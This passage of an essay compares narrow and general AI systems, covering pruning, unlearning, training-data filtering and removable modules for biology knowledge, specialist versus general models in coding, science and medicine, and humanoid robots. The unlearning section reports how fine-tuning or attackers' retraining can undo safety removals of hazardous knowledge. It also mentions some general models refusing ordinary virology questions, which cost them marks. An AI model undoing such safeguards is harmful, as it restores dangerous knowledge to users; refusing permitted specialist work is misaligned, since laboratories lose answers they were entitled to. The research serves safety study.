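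If Llama's Python skill had been concentrated in a few places, a random cut should have done more lasting damage than a targeted one. But the method for choosing which parts to cut was crude. For neurons, its importance estimates correlated fairly well with the measured effect of removing them (0.80). For the channels between layers, the correlation was only 0.05, so the choice of channels was not much better than random. A better method might find a structure that this one missed.

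Michaud and colleagues also didn't test whether the pruned Llama models had lost their other skills. The models were smaller and good at Python, but they may still have been able to write a letter or summarise an article. This doesn't matter to a firm that just wants a cheaper coding tool, but one that wants a tool that can do nothing except code has no evidence that pruning would produce it.

### Unlearning, and how long it lasts

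AI safety researchers have mostly tried to remove one dangerous subject from a model and keep everything else. Making a narrow system is nearly the opposite problem, because it means keeping one subject and removing the rest. The safety research is still useful here because both problems depend on whether skills can be separated, though its methods remove only a small part of a model's surplus capability.

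Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen skill or body of knowledge. In one widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), developers train the model on text about the unwanted subject so that its internal signals for that text point in a random direction. At the same time, they train it to keep its signals for ordinary text unchanged.

RMU can sharply lower a model's score on a subject, but later fine-tuning can reverse most of the loss, even without material on that subject. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open model. Its score on a multiple-choice biology test, used as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, while its general abilities hardly changed. Guessing scores 25% on this test. The researchers then fine-tuned the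 model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed, and its score rose to 78.3%.

Unlearning therefore seems to have left most of the biology knowledge in the model and made it harder to access. Nobody in this experiment was trying to recover that knowledge, so a developer who makes a narrow product by unlearning and then fine-tuning could undo the unlearning by accident. Jin and colleagues also tested eight other unlearning methods. Some barely lowered the biology score, some badly damaged the model's general abilities, and the methods that produced the lowest scores saw them rise again after fine-tuning.

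A determined attacker can undo such safeguards faster. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers could consistently do so within several hundred steps of retraining, and often fewer. This matters most for open models, which anyone can retrain.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. In one version, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In another, they used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training, and the filtering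 took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The filtered models had little knowledge of the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards could withstand. However, they could still answer questions using the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

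Removing whole documents from the training data wastes useful text, because an article about travel may contain one sentence about malaria. Rathi and Radford removed only the tokens that their classifier marked as medical, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. Their largest filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an ordinary one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

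On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did slightly worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine, and no worse at other subjects. Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore normal performance on medical text in a filtered model as in one treated with RMU. This gap widened as the models grew.

Rathi and Radford found another effect that could be useful in a narrow product. Their token-filtered model could still identify medical questions, and after both models were given the same further training, it refused those questions about twice as often as the ordinary model. It apparently learned to recognise unfamiliar material. A narrow system that reliably declined questions about material it wasn't trained on would avoid the gibberish that Mini-Enedina produces outside its subject.

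Filtering works well for removing one subject but is hard to extend to everything outside the job. Removing each extra subject may also remove some component skills, as the small loss in biology suggests. Filtering out everything except restaurant orders would amount to training on the narrow job alone. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a firm that wants five models, each missing different subjects, must pay for five training runs.

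### Confining a skill to a removable part

Some researchers have tried a compromise, training one general model but choosing in advance which part of it will hold a given subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parts. For certain articles on other subjects, the researchers switched those parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero.

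This removed knowledge of biology about as durably as filtering did. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn it, the same as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU needed only 50. But the model learned everything else about 5% or 6% less efficiently.

The method also works with imperfect labels, which are unavoidable in a collection of billions of documents. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, deliberately leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the Spanish, the model knew about as much of the language as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Once the labelled text had established a part of the model for Spanish, most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text was stored there too.

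*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The network had a large core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on each subject always updated that subject's module but updated the core only some of the time. The developers could then switch each module on or off, which gave 16 combinations from a single training run. For the five combinations they compared in detail, the results closely matched those of five separate models trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

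That approach comes closest to making many narrow products from one general model. A company could rent the core to a restaurant chain with every module off, and the core plus virology to a vaccine laboratory. But the restaurant's version would still contain the core, which holds most of the network's knowledge. Roland and colleagues warn that heavily overlapping skills may be impossible to separate by any method. They haven't tested their method on models as large as the leading ones, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a language model into an assistant would blur the boundaries.

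Both methods need a model trained from the beginning to allow removal. Jin and colleagues tried to add removable parts to finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that were used more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. Further training moved the dangerous knowledge into the new experts, which the researchers then deleted. They applied RMU lightly to remove some of what was left.

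The Qwen model's score on the biology test fell to 32.4% and rose only to 42.8% after the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning. The comparison with RMU is not exact, because Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning, to absorb any biology that came up, and deleted them again afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but the result doesn't show how well the removal would survive if a customer fine-tuned the model without those experts.

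They also repeated the comparison between random and chosen cuts on a model called Intern-S2, and got a different result from the one for Llama. When they deleted as many original experts at random as they had added, the biology score stayed at about 79%. Deleting the new experts cut it to 64.3%. The choice of experts mattered here because extensive training had moved some of the knowledge into the new ones, though most of it remained in the rest of the model. RMU then lowered the score to 29.6%, and fine-tuning raised it back to 55%.

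### Separate skills or one general method?

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes these models general. A model may have learned a very large number of separate skills, each with its own machinery, or something closer to a single method that it applies to every subject.

If the skills are separate, narrow systems should eventually be as strong as general ones at their own jobs. An engineer would find the parts of a general network that write Python or take orders and copy them into a much smaller network. Surplus capability would then largely result from immature tools, and firms could remove it once the tools improved. If the skills instead depend on one general method, a job that needs the method will need all of it. A narrow system for that job would have to be either weaker than a general one or a general system with some of its knowledge missing.

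The removal experiments suggest that subjects are partly separable, which gives each side some support. When Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology, the models' scores on a broad exam fell by about four to six percentage points. More than half of that fall came from biology and health questions, which make up only 15% of the exam. If all knowledge depended equally on the same parts of the model, the loss should have been spread more evenly across subjects.

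But these experiments mostly removed facts about a subject, and a model's general ability to handle language seems much harder to divide. Roland and colleagues tried an older design that gave each subject its own module, with no shared core. It performed poorly when some subjects had little data, because every module had to learn basic language separately. They also found signs that training on all the subjects together improved the model's performance on the ones they kept. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use information about the missing subject when given it.

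So present models may combine a shared command of language with knowledge that is easier to separate. If so, a developer could remove a restaurant bot's knowledge of virology and Lisp without making it much worse at taking orders. Removing its ability to write an essay would be far harder, because the bot uses the same command of language to understand what customers mean.

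## Do general models beat specialised ones at the specialists' own work?

The experiments on pruning, filtering and unlearning used research models, and none compared a finished specialist with the best general model a customer could buy. Other researchers have made that comparison in programming, the sciences and medicine. The result depends heavily on which general model they choose. A specialist usually beats the general model its developers started from, but it often loses to a newer or larger general model.

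### A programming contest

In 2024 OpenAI made o1-ioi, a specialised version of its general reasoning model o1, to compete in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the work. Engineers first trained o1 further on hard programming problems. They then designed a procedure for choosing which of its programs to submit, because the contest allows only 50 submissions per problem.

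Each olympiad problem has several subtasks that earn points separately. For every subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and a set of test inputs. Software ran the programs on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs all matched, since they were probably versions of the same solution. A formula then ranked the groups, with lower scores for programs that failed the examples in the problem statement. The system submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask.

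In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. It would have scored 156 on average with 50 of its programs chosen at random, so the engineers' procedure added almost 60 points.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the successor to o1, without the special procedure. OpenAI had o3 generate about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. They scored 395.64 points, well above the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. The specialised system had passed that mark only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. o3 had also developed its own way of checking programs during training. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs.

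OpenAI also tested the systems on past contests from Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers:

| System | Rating | Competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with further training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| An early version of o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

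Specialising o1 raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points, 134 from the extra training and 407 from the selection procedure. But o3 was rated another 510 points higher. Codeforces uses much the same formula as chess ratings, and by that formula o3 would finish ahead of the specialised system in about 19 contests out of 20.

The comparison shows that a developer can put a lot of skilled work into specialising one model and then see the next model do better without that work. It doesn't show that o3 won because it was more general. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, with more computation, and the version that took the olympiad problems had also been trained on more recent data. Some of that training may have been on programming.

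Bloomberg, the financial data company, had a similar experience with BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that it announced in March 2023 and had trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and researchers who compared the two later that year found that GPT-4 did better on most of the tasks they could compare, including questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT was still slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial documents. GPT-4 was probably much larger, so this wasn't a clean test of generality either.

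Buyers of specialised chips ran the same risk of being overtaken while general processors were improving quickly.

### Science questions

General models mostly beat specialised ones on two scientific tests from 2026. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions come with the kind of evidence laboratories produce, such as spectra, microscope images and photographs of gels. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised ones 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, scored highest, with 54.9%.

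The comparison is weaker evidence against specialisation than it looks from the averages. All four specialists belong to one family, called Intern, because few other scientific models could handle the images. One of them scored 29.0%, higher than several mid-ranking general models. Han and colleagues caution that the two groups also differ in size, training and settings. For instance, they ran several general models at maximum reasoning effort but at least three Intern models at default settings.

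The models' most common mistake, about a third of a typical model's errors, was reading an image imprecisely, such as misjudging a value on a graph. The next most common was giving the answer that a familiar scientific pattern would suggest when the image showed something else. More training on scientific papers wouldn't obviously fix either problem, and it might make the second one worse.

General models can also do worse at specialist work because of refusals and safety filters. Some of Anthropic's Claude models refused questions about viruses and virus-host interactions, or had their answers blocked by filters, and the test counted these as wrong. This would matter to a virology laboratory even if the same model scored well overall.

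In astronomy, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, used problems from the US astronomy olympiad. Models had to write out their answers, and GPT-5 gave each answer 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct or 0 for wrong. These are some of the average scores on the 204 questions without images:

| Model | Kind | Average score |
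|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.708 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 0.681 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.333 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General | 0.328 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 0.260 |

AstroSage 70B and Llama 3.1 70B each have about 70 billion parameters, so the gap of about 0.07 between their scores is a rough measure of what specialising added. The gap between Llama and GPT-5.5 was six times as large. GPT-OSS 20B, an open general model, did about as well as AstroSage despite being less than a third of its size. It scored higher, 0.488 to 0.363, when Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the answers instead. An observatory that has to run a model on its own computers might therefore do just as well with a smaller general one.

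Specialising didn't reliably help the smaller astronomy models. AstroLLaMA, with eight billion parameters, scored 0.083, while a general Llama model of the same size scored 0.120.

The olympiad questions were public, so some models may have been trained on them. Lama and colleagues also point out that the astronomy models weren't adapted from the strongest general models of the day. Their results don't show how well a specialist would do if its developers started from a stronger general model.

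### A specialist that caught up

Materials scientists have since tried something close to this. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 330 multiple-choice questions based on real research, some of it unpublished. In one, the model has to estimate the strength of one kind of braided carbon-fibre material from the measured strengths of several others. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, the highest of the general models.

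Chen and colleagues then adapted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the open model that Jin and colleagues used in their unlearning experiments. It has 35 billion parameters but uses about three billion for each token. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%.

The lead over GPT-6 Astra is fewer than six questions, which is too small to mean much, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from 48.9% to 58.4%. But it is impressive for such a small model to match a leading general one, and a company that asked many questions about materials could save a lot on running costs by using it.

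The developers trained the model in two main stages. The first used about 11 billion tokens of text, 78.5% from papers on materials and 20% from general text. The developers gave extra weight to groups of documents that had helped a stronger model answer practice questions, especially questions that connect a material's small-scale structure to the behaviour of a whole part. The second stage used about 133,000 examples of instructions and answers. Only 23,000 concerned materials, and most of the rest covered general skills such as mathematics, programming and conversation. The developers then added small components to help the model combine evidence about a material's structure at different scales.

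The result warrants caution because the same people wrote the test and made the model, and they guided its training using weaknesses the test had helped them find in other models. They kept the test questions out of the training data but included 3,400 items in matching formats.

Some of the improvement may also have been in exam technique. 232 of the questions have more than one correct option. A model gets half a mark for choosing some of the correct options and no wrong ones, but nothing if it chooses any wrong option. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an average of 3.03 options on these questions, when an average of 2.33 were correct. Four of the five general models each chose every correct option plus at least one wrong one on between 35% and 49% of these questions. GPT-6 Astra did this on 19% of them and the specialised model on 5%.

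The specialised model's score on these questions rose from 16.1% to 38.3%, which accounts for 15.6 of the 18.7 percentage points it gained overall. So it may have improved partly by learning to leave out doubtful answers. That skill would still be useful in a laboratory, where somebody might spend months testing a plausible but unsupported claim, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge of materials.

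Tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Adapting the model raised its score from 65.2% to 73.8% on one set of materials questions and from 58.4% to 72.4% on another. GPT-5 had scored 75.0% on the second set, although under different conditions. On a third set, from an entrance exam, the original and adapted models both scored about 95%. An easy test like this can hide the benefit of specialising because it leaves little room for improvement.

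This model stayed broad after it was specialised. Its average on six general tests, covering subjects such as school mathematics and everyday reasoning, rose from 79.0% to 79.8%, though its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by 2.3 points. A materials company that used it would get a specialist that also had a lot of general ability the company didn't need.

The developers had to include general text in the training to keep that breadth. In trials with smaller models, they found that training without any steadily damaged skills in mathematics, programming and Chinese. A 10% share of general text wasn't enough to prevent this, while a share of 15% to 25% did little harm to what the model learned about materials. A company that wanted only a materials tool could leave the general text out, but it would gain little in its own field.

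### Medicine

Many comparisons of this kind exist in medicine, and their results conflict more than those of the scientific tests. Those that compare a medical model with the general model it came from often show a benefit from medical training. According to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two small medical models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, scored about 17% and 20% higher respectively, in relative terms, than the general models they came from. *Medmarks* (2026) also found that medical fine-tuning helped on most of its datasets.

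But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical fine-tuning, had the best average score in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models and found that general models consistently did better than medical ones. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above the best medical model. The paper also describes smaller medical models as efficient for their size, because MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, nearly matching the general Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. Both scores are so low that I would not choose either model on this evidence.

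Medical fine-tuning can make a model worse at medical tasks. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. Meta's general Llama-3-8B answered 57.5% of one set of medical exam questions correctly, while a version fine-tuned for medicine answered 53.7%. The general models also did better across the study as a whole, although some of the medical models had been built for other work, such as simplifying text.

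Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found a possible reason: extra training on medical text may not improve a model's grasp of medical terms. They compared a general Llama model with UltraMedical, a version that had such training. When choosing a medical term's definition from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The models also read terms in patients' notes and decided whether a layperson would need each one explained. The general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

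Of the 368 cases that only UltraMedical got wrong on this second task, 367 were ordinary terms it had called jargon. The extra training seems to have made it too likely to treat any word in a clinical setting as technical. It was also more confident in its wrong answers. Keng and Sun tested only one pair of small models, so other medical models may not have this fault.

Doctors usually buy a finished product, which includes a model and the software and sources around it. Two widely used examples are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, both built on language models. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared them with three leading general models on 1,000 test items, and the general models did better. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in 2026. By then the general models were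 GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

| Test | Best general model | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 97.4% (Gemini) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
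| Open-ended medical conversations | 88.0% (GPT) | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on real questions from physicians. A reviewer of the study's first version wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) that its design and conclusions had "fundamental flaws", but accepted that the basic observation might be right. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes the heated debate that followed the study and argues that the more important question is how these products affect patients.

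*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the opposite. Practising US physicians compared answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. They rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily they could check its answers. Two of the general models were newer than those in the *Nature Medicine* study, so OpenEvidence didn't win simply because its competitors were out of date.

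The evaluation attributes the result to engineering and customisation for doctors, but notes that better prompts might have helped the general models. It also found that general models, when asked to grade the answers, often ranked them differently from the physicians and were too confident in their grades. This is a reason to be careful with any test that uses a language model as the judge, including the astronomy one.

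Both results could be right, because the tests measure different things. A licensing question has a single correct option, and the candidate doesn't have to cite anything. A doctor with a patient waiting also needs to see where an answer came from. A product that searches medical literature and shows its sources may be better at that, even if its model is weaker.

That can't be the whole explanation, since doctors from several centres in another blinded study, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, scored a general system, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, above two specialised products, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed. A hospital might still buy a specialised product with a lower score because its staff are allowed to use it with patient data. Prof. Valmed is a certified medical device in the European Union, and OpenEvidence complies with the US law on the privacy of health records.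 According to the study, not being usable with patient data had been a key limitation of publicly available general models.

### The same model with fewer tools

A firm can also specialise the set-up around a general model without changing the model. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, measured how much difference this makes. In their test, General AgentBench, agents use tools (programs that a model can call, such as a search engine) to search the web, repair software, reason about long documents and complete tasks such as customer service.

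Ten models from 2025 each did the tasks twice. In the specialised set-up, a model had only the tools meant for that kind of task. In the general set-up, it had the tools for every kind of task and had to work out which to use. All ten had lower average scores in the general set-up, and most lost between 10% and 30% of their specialised score. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1, a loss of 22.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7.0%. The largest drop in any one area was Gemini 2.5 Pro's on reasoning about long documents, from 61.3 to 24.0.

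Extra tools sometimes helped. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one set of difficult web searches rose from 16.2 to 23.1. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes made good use of tools from other areas. In one case, an agent with only a web search needed six rounds to find a particular AI model and learned little about it. An agent with all the tools looked the model up directly on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and got much fuller information.

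These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may cope better with a large choice of tools. The test shows that a general model often works better when its deployer has already decided what kind of job it is doing. A restaurant chain could get this benefit without any training by giving its bot access only to the menu, the customer's past orders and the payment system. The test included no specialised models, so it doesn't show that a narrow model would have beaten a broad one.

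### Fields where purpose-built systems lead

So far the specialists have mostly been language models, adapted from general ones or trained in much the same way. Some of the most successful specialised systems are quite different. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from more than 100,000 structures laboratories had worked out by experiment. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules. A general model asked for a new protein's structure would do best to run a program of this kind.

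Purpose-built networks also lead in weather forecasting. In 2023 DeepMind reported that its GraphCast system was more accurate than the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures it checked, and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In February 2025 the centre began running its own learned forecasting system alongside the physics-based one. These systems compete with simulations of the atmosphere, and hardly at all with language models.

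Chess engines such as Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary computer, have an even clearer lead over general models. When eight general language models played a chess tournament in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won, but several of the entrants made beginners' blunders. Newer models may play much better, but they would have to improve enormously to compete with Stockfish. An agent that can run software could use Stockfish, and the result would be a general system that includes a specialised one.

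In translation, specialised systems have largely lost their lead. Google and others spent years developing networks that could only translate. But in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems, human judges placed general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at or near the top for most language pairs. Many of the specialised competitors were by then language models fine-tuned for translation. Specialised systems have stayed more competitive in languages with little written text, because general models have had less chance to learn them.

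Small specialised models were still a good choice in 2024 for text classification, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Bucher and Martini reported that year that small models fine-tuned on labelled examples were more accurate than ChatGPT and Claude working from instructions alone. They compared the models on several tasks, including judging the sentiment of news and the emotions in a text. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. Specialised systems' leads in protein structure, weather and chess are probably safer, since they don't depend on how well a system understands language.

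### What the winning specialists have in common

AlphaFold, GraphCast and Stockfish all take inputs in a fixed form, such as a sequence of amino acids, a grid of weather measurements or a position on a chessboard. Their developers also had plenty of correct answers to train them on, or an easy way to produce more. Laboratories had published protein structures for decades, weather services had kept detailed records, and a chess program can play as many games as its developers have the computing power to run. Training these systems on novels or legal contracts would help them little. Users also can't make unusual requests of a chess engine, because it accepts only chess positions.

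The specialists that did well with language kept the broad command of it that the job needed and added something that general models lacked. FrontierMat's developers started with a recent general model and gave it a large body of research papers. OpenEvidence combines language models with medical sources and software designed for doctors. BloombergGPT and o1-ioi had useful additions too, but much stronger general models soon came out. To keep such a lead, a developer has to repeat the work as general models improve, which adds to the cost of specialising.

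The restaurant bot is more like OpenEvidence than like Stockfish, because its customers write in everyday language. The chain would supply its menu, allergen records and old orders, and a model fine-tuned on these might take orders more accurately than the best general model on the market.

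## Why build human-like machines for single jobs?

A warehouse that needs crates moved from a trolley to a conveyor belt can buy a fixed arm, a wheeled machine or a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). Like a general language model used for a single task, the humanoid can do much more than the job requires, and most of its physical abilities, such as climbing stairs or opening doors, aren't needed to move crates. Some companies have used humanoids for jobs as narrow as this one.

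### The case for the human shape

People design the stairs, door handles, shelves and power tools in homes and factories to suit their own bodies, so a robot of roughly human size with two hands could in principle take over a job without anyone redesigning the workplace. Isaac Asimov gave this argument to a character in his robot fiction, and makers of humanoid robots still rely on it.

A human-like shape may also help with training. Figure, an American robot company, says its humanoids see and move enough like people to learn from everyday video of human activity. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up, and uses the recordings to train its Optimus humanoid. A wheeled robot with a suction cup could copy fewer of these movements.

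Makers also hope to sell one design in very large numbers. Figure's chief executive describes a choice between millions of kinds of robot that each do one task and a single humanoid that can do millions of tasks. A single design would let a company spread its development costs over many customers, as chip makers do.

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes these arguments and rejects them. Brooks cofounded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built humanoids since 1992. He also has a commercial interest, because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Brooks thinks investors in humanoids are wasting their money.

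### Touch, falling and price

Brooks mainly objects that video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she takes about four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

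Brooks doubts that neural networks will learn hand movements from large amounts of data the way they learned to handle speech, pictures and language. He argues that engineers had carefully prepared the data for those earlier tasks. Speech recognition, for instance, used signal processing from the telephone industry, which had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need to understand it. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording, storing and playing back touch.

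A reader commenting on the essay objected that sceptics once made a similar argument about language. They thought a program could not master words without experiencing the things they refer to, but language models became fluent from text alone. Enough video might likewise make up for the lack of touch. But the same reader pointed out that the internet supplied the text, and that no collection of skilled hand movements is nearly as large.

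Walking is a separate problem. Present humanoids use powerful motors to correct their balance, and if one falls anyway, its metal legs can swing fast enough to injure somebody. The danger grows quickly with size. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that it then needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. It would also fall twice as far, releasing about 16 times as much energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it is walking.

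A robot that needs three metres of clearance can't work beside people in an aisle. If a company fences off an area for the robot, that area no longer has to suit human bodies, and Brooks asks why the company wouldn't put a special-purpose machine there. A commenter on the essay, who appears to work for Agility Robotics, the maker of a humanoid called Digit, replied that factories already accept fenced work areas for robots. The commenter also gave two years as a conservative estimate of when an industrial humanoid could safely leave those areas.

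Brooks also doubts that humanoids will become cheap the way computer chips did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his guess that better design might cut prices by a factor of four, because a machine that lifts real loads can shrink only so far. He may be too pessimistic about price, at least for small robots. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree advertised a humanoid for about $6,000, although it weighed only about 25 kilograms and was not meant for heavy factory work.

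Buyers can often do without the human shape. A wheeled robot is much less likely than a legged one to fall over when its power fails, and an arm bolted to the floor doesn't have to balance at all. Factories can fit one kind of arm with different grippers, so they don't need a new robot for every task. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of gripper with two parallel fingers. Workplaces change to suit machines, too. According to Brooks, shippers have adopted soft packaging partly because robots with suction cups can pick it up easily.

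Amazon, which said in 2025 that it had more than a million robots in its warehouses, arranged many buildings around low wheeled machines that carry shelves to the workers. Such rebuilding is expensive, and some owners can't do it. The human shape therefore has its clearest advantage where there are stairs or narrow spaces, the work changes during the day, and the owner can't change the building. It has few advantages for a single job on a flat floor.

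### Loading metal at BMW

One of the best-documented jobs for a humanoid robot was in BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In 2025 a robot called Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them, three at a time, on a frame where ordinary industrial arms welded them. It had to place each part within five millimetres of the right position.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that during an 11-month deployment, the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. BMW Group gives similar totals but a period of ten months. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is about 125 shifts, or six months of weekdays, so the robot probably spent the rest of the time in testing and preparation.

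Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says that two robots took part in the trial. Fortune reported in April 2025, citing a BMW spokesman, that only one was working at a time, although Figure's founder had spoken of a fleet.

Figure set three targets for the job. The robot had to complete a cycle in 84 seconds, load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and finish each shift without anyone having to pause or reset it. The company published these targets but didn't say how often the robot met them.

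The totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours work out to an average of 150 seconds per set of three parts. This is well over the 84-second target, but the robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the production line, so the average doesn't show that it worked too slowly.

Figure also estimates that its robots walked more than 200 miles in about 1.2 million steps. That is around 11 metres per car, in steps of 27 centimetres. A wheeled robot could easily cover that distance on a level factory floor, and the machines next to the humanoid were fixed arms. The human-like forearm failed more often than any other part, because it had to fit three directions of movement, wiring and electronics into a small, hot space.

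BMW continued with humanoids after the trial. It plans to use the newer Figure 03 to put parts in the right order for the assembly line, and it has announced tests in Germany on high-voltage batteries and component manufacturing. The German tests will use Hexagon's AEON, a humanoid with wheels at the ends of its legs. Brooks had predicted that wheels would replace feet and that people would still call the robots humanoid.

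### Moving crates with Digit

Agility's Digit has done similarly repetitive work in a warehouse near Atlanta that handles Spanx clothing. According to Agility Robotics, Digit takes plastic crates from wheeled robots and puts them on conveyors. The logistics company GXO (2023) announced a trial there in December 2023. An early report, TTNews' *GXO Logistics Testing Humanoid Robot at Georgia Facility*, described the robot as "a little slow". In 2024, GXO and Agility signed a multi-year contract under which GXO pays for the robots as a service.

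The fleet was small. Goldman (2024) wrote that only a handful of Digits were available anywhere in July 2024, though the companies did not specify the number of robots (Robotics 24/7, *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics*).

Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* announced the total in November 2025, and the trade site Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported it as the company's claim. Together, the robots moved about 200 totes per weekday if the count began with the trial in December 2023, or nearly 300 if it began with the contract in mid-2024. A person moving one tote every 15 seconds could do either amount in about 75 minutes or less. But the daily figures are averages over a long period, and the robots may have been much faster by the end.

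Digit moved totes from wheeled robots to a conveyor. Companies often leave such jobs between machines to a person because they are too small or too awkward to justify another installation. A fixed arm could probably have moved the totes, but it would have been harder to use elsewhere the following week. GXO was therefore paying partly for the option of giving the robot other work.

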